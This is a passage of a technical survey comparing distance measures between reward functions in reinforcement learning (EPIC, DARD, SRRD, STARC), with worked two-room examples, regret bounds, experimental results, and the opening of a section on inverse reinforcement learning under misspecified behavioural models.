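The environment determines which changes are harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates the theorem to make this explicit. Shaping has to use the agent's discount factor, and redistribution has to use the real transition probabilities. If a designer shapes the two-room reward with the same Φ but a discount factor of 1, Right gets a return of 6 and Swap only 5, so the best policy changes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that if episodes end, the potential must be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise the agent gets a bonus that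 depends on where it finishes.

### EPIC

Canonicalisation replaces each reward function with a standard representative of all the rewards equivalent to it, so that a distance can compare the representatives. Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea with their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It uses the formula

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

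where S and S′ are states drawn independently from some chosen distribution and A is an action drawn from another. The formula adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers R(s, a, s′) by 1, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by 1, and the formula subtracts that average. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way.

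In the two rooms, suppose rewards depend only on the agent's move and states are drawn uniformly. Under R, the average reward is 2.5 for moves that start in the left room, 0.5 for moves that start in the right room, and 1.5 overall. The canonical reward for crossing to the right is therefore 5 + ½ × 0.5 − 2.5 − ½ × 1.5 = 2.

| Move | R | R after shaping | R̃ | Canonical form of R, shaped or not | Canonical form of R̃ |
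|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Left to right | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Right to left | 0 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right to right | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The second step removes differences in scale. EPIC computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. With the four moves weighted equally, R and R̃ have a correlation of 0.95 and an EPIC distance of 0.16.

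Gleave and colleagues prove that optimal-policy regret, as an absolute loss of true return, is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D(R, R̃) / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the Euclidean size of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the best policies for R and R̃ do: at every time step, neither policy may make any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. K therefore turns an average error over the coverage distribution into a limit on the error along the agent's path, and 1/(1 − γ) adds up the steps.

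The bound goes to zero as the distance does, but the constants are large. In the two rooms, K is 2 and the bound is at least 26, although the true return has a range of only 5 and the actual loss is zero. A uniform coverage distribution guarantees only that K is at most |S|²|A|, which is very large in realistic environments.

EPIC's canonicalisation does not depend on the transition probabilities or the starting states, so a designer can use it before knowing where the agent will be deployed. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but a learned reward ranks them A, C, B. In training the agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Comparing the rewards can reveal this problem, but testing the trained policy would not. In one of the paper's grid worlds, two rewards called Path and Cliff have the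 same best policy as long as moves always succeed. When the agent can slip, only Cliff makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

The main experiment used a maze in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions by four methods, trained agents on each, and scored the agents with the true reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They measured EPIC distance over transitions from a random policy and over a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

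| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random policy | EPIC distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Imitation, reward on states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
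| Imitation, reward on states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, learned rewards with small distances led to good returns. The researchers also designed a reward by hand, called Mirage, to be misleading. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random behaviour seldom reaches that spot, so the distance measured on random behaviour is smaller for Mirage than for any of the learned rewards, yet training on Mirage leads to very poor returns. Measured on an expert's transitions, Mirage's distance is even smaller, at 0.00005. The theorem allows this because K becomes enormous when the proxy's best policy visits places that the coverage distribution hardly ever includes.

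### DARD

EPIC ignores the dynamics, so when it averages the reward for leaving a state, it pairs that state with next states from anywhere, including ones that no action could reach. A hand-written formula can handle such transitions, but a learned reward function has not been trained on anything like them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned model's reward for that transition is likely to be arbitrary.

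Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, keeps the Pearson distance and changes the canonicalisation to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ one it could reach from s′, according to a model of the environment. Potential shaping still cancels. In the two-room example DARD equals EPIC, because the agent can get from either room to either room.

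Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in a navigation task with bouncing balls and in a simulated robot arm. One reward equalled a shaped version of the true reward on feasible transitions and returned random noise on infeasible ones. In the navigation task, agents trained on it did as well as agents trained on the true reward, yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, while its DARD distance was 0. In the arm task, an agent trained on a reward learned by regression scored 82, and one trained on a reward learned from preferences scored 33. EPIC, measured over random behaviour, wrongly placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the regression reward). DARD correctly placed the regression reward closer (0.050, against 0.064 for the preference reward).

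DARD's ranking of rewards is more reliable than the sizes of its distances. That gap of 0.014 is too small to suggest that one agent would score less than half as much as the other, and the good reward's distance rises from 0.050 to 0.184 when it is computed over an expert's transitions. DARD also does badly when neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with tiny time steps, because noise in the reward model then outweighs the differences. It needs a good model of the environment, though a learned one mostly worked in these tests. Wulfe and colleagues published no regret bound for DARD.

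### What EPIC and DARD get wrong

In the appendices to *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues strengthen EPIC's guarantee by showing that a bound of the same form holds for any switch between policies that does not lower the proxy return, not just for optimal policies. But the bound is still relative to the size of the reward function. They also prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment, meaning that no constant turns the EPIC distance into a bound on loss as a share of the range of the true reward.

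The two-room example shows how this happens when moves fail one time in five. R and −R rank all policies in opposite orders. Suppose we add a term to both that is 100 when the agent lands in the room it chose and −400 when it doesn't. The term averages zero for every state and action, so no policy's expected return changes and the worst-case regret is still 100%. But the term accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so the EPIC distance between them is 0.006 when every combination of room, action and next room is weighted equally. EPIC's bound still holds because the term also makes ‖R‖₂ much larger.

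The same counterexample applies to DARD. Its correction terms, like EPIC's, don't depend on the action the agent took, so they can't cancel a reward term that does. Making that term larger brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero, so DARD has no bound relative to the range either.

EPIC also errs in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that it can separate two rewards that order policies identically in every environment. Suppose one reward gives 1 for choosing to go right from the left room, wherever the agent ends up. Another gives 1 for the same choice if the agent lands on the left and 2 if it lands on the right. Both give 0 for everything else. Whatever the chance of failure, both rewards have a positive average for that choice and zero elsewhere, so one return is always a positive multiple of the other. Yet their EPIC distance is 0.22, larger than the 0.16 between R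 and R̃, which do disagree.

Skalse and colleagues first criticise DARD's last term, which depends on both s and s′ in a way that no potential shaping can. The canonicalised reward may therefore rank policies differently from the original, and canonicalising twice can give a different result from canonicalising once. The last term can also reintroduce impossible transitions. For example, suppose an agent moves along a line one step at a time. From 1 it can reach 0, and from 2 it can reach 3, so the formula for canonicalising its move from 1 to 2 uses the reward for jumping from 0 to 3.

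Their formal counterexample has three states in a loop, and both actions always lead to the next state. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, the first reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and the second is the reverse. Every policy has zero return under both rewards, but with γ = 0.9 and all transitions weighted equally, possible or not, the DARD distance between the rewards is 0.998, almost the maximum.

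Some of this criticism can be answered. The three-state example needs a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions, whereas Wulfe and colleagues sampled theirs by running a policy. On the transitions an agent can make in that loop, both canonical rewards are zero, so there is nothing left to compare. Wulfe and colleagues also noticed the problem with the last term, and they report that their learned rewards were fairly insensitive to it. The example of the agent on a line shows that this problem can still arise with realistic coverage.

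The best defence of EPIC is that S′-redistribution is harmless only under particular dynamics. The reward that gives 10 for a successful crossing and −15 for a failed one matches R when moves fail one time in five. If they failed half the time, it would average −2.5 and penalise crossing. A designer who doesn't know the dynamics has good reason to treat these rewards as different. This defence doesn't apply to the pair that agrees in every environment, or to the near-zero distance between rewards with opposite orderings. Both distances still carry information in practice, since each had a correlation of about 0.78 with regret in Skalse and colleagues' tests on random environments. I'd use them to screen out bad proxies, but not to certify a good one.

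### Distances proposed since

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that missing transitions distort the averages EPIC estimates from samples. A 10-by-10 grid, for example, has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In a test with eight states, differently shaped versions of one reward should all have had the same canonical value. The standard deviation of that value across the versions was 0 with full data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

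The SRRD distance has eight reward terms, while EPIC and DARD have four, and it draws most of them from transitions that tend to appear in the data. The paper's main theorem limits how much shaping can remain after canonicalisation, relative to the size of the reward. With M the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These limits support SRRD less than they appear to, because in the worst case the remaining shaping has the same limit, 2M, for all three distances. The proof then divides by Z times the number of reward terms still in use, so SRRD has the smallest limit because it has more terms.

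The experiments are more convincing. Nyanhongo and colleagues used each distance to identify which agent a reward function came from, across seven domains that included StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. It also has an upper bound on optimal-policy regret, adapted from EPIC's. SRRD removes shaping and scale but not S′-redistribution, so it also fails on the example with the reward of 100 or −400.

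Other researchers compare rankings directly. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), measures how well a reward function reproduces a person's ranking of behaviours. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula for a finite set of pairs:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P counts the pairs that person and reward order the same way, Q the pairs they order oppositely, X the pairs tied only by the reward and Y those tied only by the person. The result runs from −1 to 1. If a person ranked the four deterministic two-room policies as R does, R̃ would agree on five pairs and tie the sixth, for a score of 0.91. A score like this needs no numerical true reward, but it says nothing about policies outside the sample, and the two-room proxy goes wrong precisely there.

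Some recent distances are designed for a particular use of the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) includes a best-response distance, which adds up the true reward lost by acting on each successive estimate of it. This sum is optimal-policy regret, so it needs no separate bound, but computing it requires the best action under every estimate. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), the distance meant for planning is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies. Like optimal-policy regret, it therefore ignores differences in how the two rewards rank suboptimal policies.

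For language models, most comparisons of reward models are descriptive. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score possible answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and measured how far their rankings agreed. All the correlations were positive, but the models differed substantially. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares two reward models by rescaling each one's scores to mean zero and variance one, then computing the maximum mean discrepancy between the two distributions. This measure ignores which response got which score. If a model's rescaled scores are distributed symmetrically around zero, flipping the sign of every score reverses the ranking but leaves the distribution unchanged, so the discrepancy is zero.

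*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) does give a guarantee for training that maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ideally, the trained model gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The gap in true reward between a model trained on the proxy and one trained on the true reward grows with the size of the proxy's errors, measured on the original model's responses, and with 1/λ. In this setting, multiplying the reward by 100 has the same effect as dividing λ by 100, so R and 100R, which EPIC treats as identical, produce different models.

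*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) offers a check that takes less compute for developers replacing one reward model with another. They sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, score them with both models, and compute the covariance between the change in score and some behaviour, such as length. The sign of the covariance forecasts whether training will increase the behaviour. Forecasting the size of the change in behaviour requires data from an earlier edit, and the forecast may fail once training has moved the policy far from where it started.

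## STARC distances and their two-sided bound on regret

EPIC and DARD can assign a near-zero distance to two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders, because neither distance removes S′-redistribution. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues remove it along with potential shaping and scale, so that only differences that affect the policy ordering remain. They prove that the resulting distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so this regret must be low for a proxy close to the true reward and high for one far from it. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and refers to a family of distances that share the same three steps.

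### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

The first step is canonicalisation, as in EPIC, but with a stricter definition. The canonicalisation function c must be linear. It may change a reward only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and it must give two rewards the same canonical form exactly when they differ by nothing else. The main example is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

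Here S′ is a next state drawn from the environment's transition probabilities for s and a. V(s) is the expected return from s under R when the agent follows some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. Any fixed policy works, as long as the same one is used for both rewards.

Averaging over S′ removes the effect of S′-redistribution, since it leaves only the expected reward for each state and action. The V terms remove the effect of shaping. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state, so −V(s) rises by Φ(s) and γV(S′) falls by γΦ(S′), which cancels what the shaping added. The resulting canonical reward is what the agent gains by taking action a once and then returning to the fixed policy, compared with following the fixed policy from the start.

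The second step divides the canonical reward by its size, which removes scale. Any norm can measure the size. A norm is zero only for the zero vector, grows in proportion to the vector, and is never larger for the sum of two vectors than their two norms added together. If the canonical reward is zero everywhere, the original reward was trivial, and the canonical reward is left at zero. The third step measures the distance between the two normalized rewards, using any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm.

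*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses one STARC distance as its standard. This distance replaces each reward R with the reward of smallest Euclidean norm among those that differ from R only by shaping and S′-redistribution. The replacement is the projection of R onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ, which removes the part of R that contributes the same amount to return under every policy. The two resulting rewards are then scaled, and the distance is half the Euclidean distance between them, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

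### The two rooms by hand

VAL uses the value function V of an agent that moves at random. In the two-room example, this agent earns an average of 2.5 under R for a move from the left room and 0.5 for a move from the right room. Its average value across the rooms, m, satisfies m = 1.5 + ½m, so m is 3. V is 2.5 + ½ × 3 = 4 in the left room and 0.5 + ½ × 3 = 2 in the right room, so the canonical reward for crossing from left to right is 5 − 4 + ½ × 2 = 2.

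| Move | R | R̃ | VAL of R | VAL of R̃ | Minimal-norm form of R | Minimal-norm form of R̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Left to right | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Right to left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Right to right | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Euclidean size | 5.10 | 3.74 | 2.83 | 2.24 | 2.68 | 2.19 |

The zeros in the VAL column for R mean that an agent in the right room loses nothing whether it stays or crosses. Staying earns 1 and leaves it in a room worth 2, and crossing earns 0 and takes it to a room worth 4. With γ = ½, staying is worth 1 + ½ · 2 = 2 and crossing is worth 0 + ½ · 4 = 2.

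The distance between R and R̃ is half the gap between their canonical forms after each is divided by its size. This distance is 0.160 for VAL and 0.154 for the minimal-norm version. EPIC also gives 0.160, because moves always succeed here and a random mover is equally likely to land in either room.

The distances differ once moves can fail. When moves fail one time in five, adding a term worth 100 on success and −400 on failure to both R and −R brings their EPIC distance down to 0.006. Their VAL distance is 1, the maximum, because VAL averages the term to zero. The pair of rewards that agreed in every environment but had an EPIC distance of 0.22 has a VAL distance of 0. The two rewards in the three-state loop, which had a DARD distance of 0.998, also have a VAL distance of 0 because they differ only on transitions that never happen.

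### Reading a distance as an angle

If the second step uses the Euclidean norm, every non-trivial reward becomes an arrow of length 1. Two such arrows at an angle θ have a gap of 2 sin(θ/2) between their tips, so half the gap is

d = sin(θ/2).

A distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, 0.707 to a right angle, and 1 to exactly opposite directions. The two-room proxy is about 18 degrees from the true reward. A trivial reward has no direction and stays at the origin, so it is exactly 0.5 from every non-trivial reward.

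*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* says that roughly orthogonal rewards are about 0.5 apart, and that almost all rewards are, but its own formula gives 0.707. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, the space of canonical rewards has 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that large are usually within about six degrees of a right angle, so most pairs of rewards are between 0.67 and 0.74 apart.

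The angle also shows how much error a reward can absorb. Suppose R̃ equals R plus an error whose Euclidean size is a fraction f of the size of R's minimal-norm form. However the error points, it can turn the arrow by at most arcsin f, so an error of 10% keeps the distance to about 0.05. (The same paper has a version of this rule, but it converts distance to angle as if nobody had halved the gap, which makes the permitted error about half what it should be.)

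On the round disc of policies from the earlier comparison of criteria, the distance also translates directly into regret.

| Distance | Angle | Worst-case regret | Optimal-policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6° | 10% | 0.25% |
| 0.16 | 18° | 32% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 87% | 25% |
| 0.707 | 90° | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 180° | 100% | 100% |

On the disc, worst-case regret lies between d and 2d, and optimal-policy regret is exactly d². The theorems in *STARC* extend the two-sided bound on worst-case regret to every finite environment, with different constants.

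### Why a small distance guarantees low regret

A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R and R̃ and all policies π and π′ with J̃(π′) ≥ J̃(π),

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̃).

The bracket is the range of the true reward, so soundness means that worst-case regret is never more than U times the distance.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound by starting from a crude bound of 2c/(1 − γ) on the loss, where c is the largest difference between the two rewards on any transition. This bound works much better on standardised rewards than on raw ones. In a finite environment, every norm is within a constant factor of every other, so a small STARC distance means that c is small for the standardised rewards.

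This bounds the loss in standardised return, and the proof then converts that bound into one on the loss in the original return. Canonicalising adds the same constant to every policy's return, so it doesn't change any losses. Scaling divides every loss by the size of the canonical reward, so the proof multiplies the bound by that size.

The last step compares the size of the canonical reward with the range of the true reward. The range is also a norm on canonical rewards. It scales in proportion to the reward, satisfies the triangle inequality, and is zero only for the zero vector, because the only canonical reward that gives every policy the same return is zero everywhere. The two norms are therefore within a constant factor of each other, and the product of all the constants is U.

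This last step fails for EPIC. Its canonical form can be large even when every policy gets the same return, as with the term containing 100 and −400. The range of returns is therefore not a norm on EPIC's canonical rewards, and no constant multiple of it bounds their size.

In the two-room pair, the VAL arrows are 0.32 apart, so no entry differs by more than 0.32, and the proof bounds the loss in standardised return by 2 × 0.32/(1 − ½) = 1.28. Multiplying by the size of the canonical reward, 2.83, gives a regret bound of 3.6, or 72% of the range. The minimal-norm version gives a bound of 66%, consistent with the paper's remark that minimal forms lead to tighter bounds. The actual worst-case regret is 30%.

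### Why a large distance guarantees high regret

Soundness alone is a weak requirement. A distance that put every pair of different rewards at 1 would be sound, with U = 1, and would tell a designer nothing. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for all R and R̃, some pair of policies with J̃(π′) ≥ J̃(π) satisfies

J(π) − J(π′) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̃).

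The definition also requires a distance of zero between any two trivial rewards. If a distance is complete, a large value means that some switch from one policy to another substantially lowers the true reward without lowering the proxy reward.

The proof that STARC distances are complete uses the distance between two rewards to derive a lower bound on the angle between them, then uses that angle to derive a lower bound on loss. It first shows that two standardised rewards that are far apart must point in different directions. Standardised rewards lie on a surface that encloses a convex region around the origin, and two points on this surface cannot be far apart if they lie in nearly the same direction. The proof then projects both rewards onto the directions in which occupancy measures can vary. Projection may narrow the angle, but only by a limited factor, because it is an invertible linear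 map on canonical rewards.

The argument uses the same ball of occupancy measures that made the strict definition unusable. Among the ball's diameters along which the proxy return is constant, we choose the one along which the true return falls fastest. Moving from one end to the other, a length b, lowers the true return by b · |r| · sin θ, where r is the projected true reward and θ is the angle between it and the projected proxy. For angles up to 90 degrees, sin θ is at least 2θ/π, so the loss grows at least in proportion to the angle, and hence to the distance. A further comparison of norms puts the bound in terms of the range instead of |r|.

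A trivial proxy has no direction, but its worst-case regret is 100%, so the inequality holds for any small enough L.

### Equivalent up to constant factors

Suppose two distances d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete. Completeness of the first and soundness of the second trap the same quantity between them:

L₁ · d₁ ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U₂ · d₂.

So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and the same argument with the roles swapped bounds d₂ by a multiple of d₁. This is Proposition 7 of *STARC*. Any distance that bounds worst-case regret from both sides therefore equals every STARC distance up to constant factors. Such a distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically.

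Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how one should measure the difference between rewards. The answer is complete for identifying proxies with worst-case regret near zero, since all sound and complete distances approach zero together. But these distances are equivalent only up to constant factors, which matter in practice. Two equivalent distances can disagree about which of two mediocre proxies is closer to the true reward, and the paper's experiments show large differences in performance among STARC distances.

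### What this adds to approximate unhackability

The two theorems in *STARC* come close to characterising approximate unhackability, which ignores losses of up to ε, although the paper doesn't discuss this notion. The symbol e denotes the tolerance ε divided by the range of the true reward.

If d(R, R̃) ≤ e/U, soundness caps every loss at ε, so the proxy is approximately unhackable. If d(R, R̃) > e/L, completeness means some switch loses more than ε without lowering the proxy return. Approximate unhackability doesn't count switches that leave the proxy return unchanged, but this makes no real difference for non-trivial proxies on the set of all stochastic policies. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for approximate unhackability. Between e/U and e/L, the distance alone doesn't determine whether the proxy is approximately unhackable. On the round disc, where U is 2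 and L is 1, a tolerance of 10% of the range makes distances up to 0.05 safe and distances above 0.1 unsafe.

The trivial proxy is again the exception, because it passes at every tolerance even though its distance is 0.5. The distance is the better criterion here for a designer who wants a useful proxy.

Under the strict definition, which has zero tolerance, the only non-trivial proxies that pass are those whose arrow points in exactly the same direction as the true reward's. With any tolerance above zero, every proxy whose arrow is within some angle of the true reward's passes, including infinitely many that rank policies differently from R. A designer no longer has to get the reward exactly right, and small errors in the standardised reward cause proportionally small losses.

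The permitted region is still a tiny part of the whole space, because hardly any directions in 96 dimensions lie within six degrees of a given one. A proxy will fall inside that region only if someone designs it carefully.

### Tests on random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well different distances predict regret in 192 randomly generated environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action could lead to only some of the states, since otherwise the agent's choices would hardly matter. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random rewards, some of them sparse, rescaled or shaped. Random rewards are nearly always close to orthogonal, so to get close pairs as well as distant ones, they also moved from one reward of each pair towards the other in 16 steps. This gave 49,152 comparisons.

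They combined six canonicalisation options, including none, with seven ways of normalising and six ways of measuring distance. They had 223 measures to compare after leaving out a few combinations that didn't converge and adding regret itself.

| Canonicalisation | Norm for scaling and distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Euclidean | 0.618 |
| EPIC | Euclidean | 0.778 |
| DARD | Euclidean | 0.782 |
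| VAL | Euclidean | 0.856 |
| VAL | Sum of absolute values | 0.873 |

With the same norms, VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 cases. Normalising mattered even more. Without it, no measure had a correlation above about 0.33.

The choice of norm also had a large effect on the correlation. Weighting each transition by its probability raised EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.823 and DARD's from 0.782 to 0.831, and one variant of DARD reached 0.861, slightly ahead of VAL with the Euclidean norm. Among the normalised VAL distances, the correlation ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, although they are all equivalent by Proposition 7. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a measure outside the STARC family. This measure removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, and uses a norm weighted by transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues suggest that such weighting has much of the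 same effect as removing S′-redistribution, because it ignores impossible transitions and reduces the influence of rare ones.

So the experiment supports canonicalising in a way that accounts for the environment's dynamics, but it doesn't isolate the advantage of meeting the formal definition. It also doesn't test the theorems, which concern worst-case regret. The experiment measures optimal-policy regret, which is the loss under one reward from using the other's best policy, as a share of the range and averaged over both directions. On the disc this regret is the square of the distance, so even a perfect distance would not have a correlation of exactly 1 with it. The minimal-norm version, which most of the theory uses, took too much computation to include.

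### A robot arm

The second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm whose fingertip has to reach a target. Its eleven state variables and two actions are continuous, so its transitions can't all be listed. Skalse and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate V for a random policy, and estimated the VAL distance from sampled transitions. They didn't halve the distances this time, so the distances range from 0 to 2.

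| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Exact or expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward plus random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a weaker pull to a second target | 1.26 | small |
| Random linear reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are wrong. A reward that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does came out at 0.90 instead of 0, which corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. The paper attributes this to the estimate adding up absolute values, so that all noise increases the distance. That can't be the full explanation, because the estimated distance for the negative of the true reward was too small. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both results, because they weaken any relationship between the rewards and so move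 every estimate towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards.

This may not matter for ranking candidate proxies, but it does matter for a guarantee. Even with constants as favourable as the disc's, an estimate of 0.90 allows a worst-case regret of 90%, so a designer who measured a perfect proxy this way could not certify it.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorems establish that U and L exist for each environment, but not that they are near 1. U is large where the agent's choices have little effect on what the designer cares about. When the disc is squeezed to a tenth of its width, the proxy at 10 degrees has a distance of 0.087 and a worst-case regret of 87%, which is ten times the distance. The ratio approaches 20 as the angle shrinks. The constant from the soundness proof also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee weakens as the agent looks further ahead. In small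 environments, a designer can compute the distance exactly in a reasonable time. In large ones, the designer will usually have only an estimate of d and no useful value for U.

The distance itself also depends on the environment. Suppose again that moves fail one time in five, and add to R a term T that equals 100 when an attempt to cross from left to right succeeds and −400 when it fails. T averages zero, so R + kT and R − kT are at distance 0 for any k. If the failure rate drops to 19%, T averages 5 per attempt. For large k, R + kT then favours crossing above everything else and R − kT favours avoiding it, and the distance between them approaches 1 as k grows. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist whenever the transition probabilities differ at all, even for a single action in a single state. They also exist for any change in the discount factor, provided actions affect where the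 agent goes.

Skalse and colleagues don't regard this dependence as a serious limitation, because VAL requires only sampled transitions, which can come from the environment where the agent will work. This is fine for a simulator, but it helps less if the environment may change after deployment, the case EPIC was designed to handle by leaving the dynamics out.

All the theorems also assume finitely many states and actions. The proofs repeatedly use the fact that norms differ only by constant factors, which can fail in infinite-dimensional spaces. VAL still gives a number in a continuous environment like Reacher, but no theorem connects that number to regret.

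A more basic obstacle is that computing d(R, R̃) requires R, and designers who could write down the true reward would not need a proxy. They can still use the distance to test a learning method on benchmark tasks where the true reward is known, or to prove that a method will learn a reward within some distance of the true one, but not to check a finished proxy for a task whose true reward nobody can specify.

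Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of regret as fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* makes a similar remark about STARC distances. A proxy for the two-room reward shows how strict these distances can be. The proxy gives a reward of 1 for crossing from right to left and 0 for everything else. Its best policy is Swap, since an agent has to cross over before it can cross back, and Swap is also best under R. Optimal-policy regret is therefore zero, but the VAL distance is 0.58 and worst-case regret is 90%.

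Whether that assessment is too harsh depends on how well the agent learns. The proxy is as good as the true reward if training always finds the best policy, but if training stops at Left, the agent gets half the maximum proxy return and the minimum true return.

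## Whether small modelling errors yield a reward close to the true one

Designers who cannot write down the true reward can try to learn it by watching someone who acts on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this by looking for a reward that explains an observed policy, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Engineers who only want to copy an expert's behaviour don't need to recover the expert's real reward. But if they want an agent to learn and pursue what a person wants, the learned reward becomes a proxy R̃ for the person's true reward R, and errors in it matter.

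An IRL algorithm infers reward from behaviour using a behavioural model, which assumes how a person's policy depends on their reward. The usual models are much simpler than people are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* cites a study that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from these models. Since no model will be perfect, Skalse and Abate ask whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward, as measured by the STARC distance between R and R̃. They find that some modelling errors are harmless, but that others, such as a slightly wrong discount rate, rule out any general guarantee.

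### Three models of behaviour

The simplest model, optimality, assumes that the person always takes a best action. The other two allow for mistakes.

Boltzmann rationality assumes that better actions are more likely. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of a in s is then proportional to

exp(β · Q\*(s, a)).

The parameter β is known as the temperature, although a higher β means less randomness.

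Maximal causal entropy (MCE) assumes that the person maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus α times the entropy of their action choices, a measure of their randomness. An MCE agent prefers plans that leave room for error. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a direct train and a route with several connections that is slightly faster if the traveller catches them all. An optimal agent takes the faster route, while someone who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer the direct train.

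In the two-room example, with the true reward R, β = 1 and α = 1, the models predict the following behaviour.

| Model | In left room, go right | In right room, go left |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann rationality | 97% | 66% |
| Maximal causal entropy | 97% | 63% |

The two noisy models predict more mistakes in the right room because the actions there differ less in value. Going left from the right room is worth 3.3 and staying is worth 2.7, while in the left room the two actions are worth 6.7 and 3.3.

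### What it means to tolerate a wrong model

Let f be the function the algorithm assumes a person uses to turn a reward into a policy, and let g be the function the person really uses. The algorithm observes the policy g(R), where R is the true reward, and returns some reward R̃ for which f(R̃) = g(R). This describes an algorithm with unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model.

Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

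1. If f(R̃) = g(R), then R̃ and R are at most ε apart.
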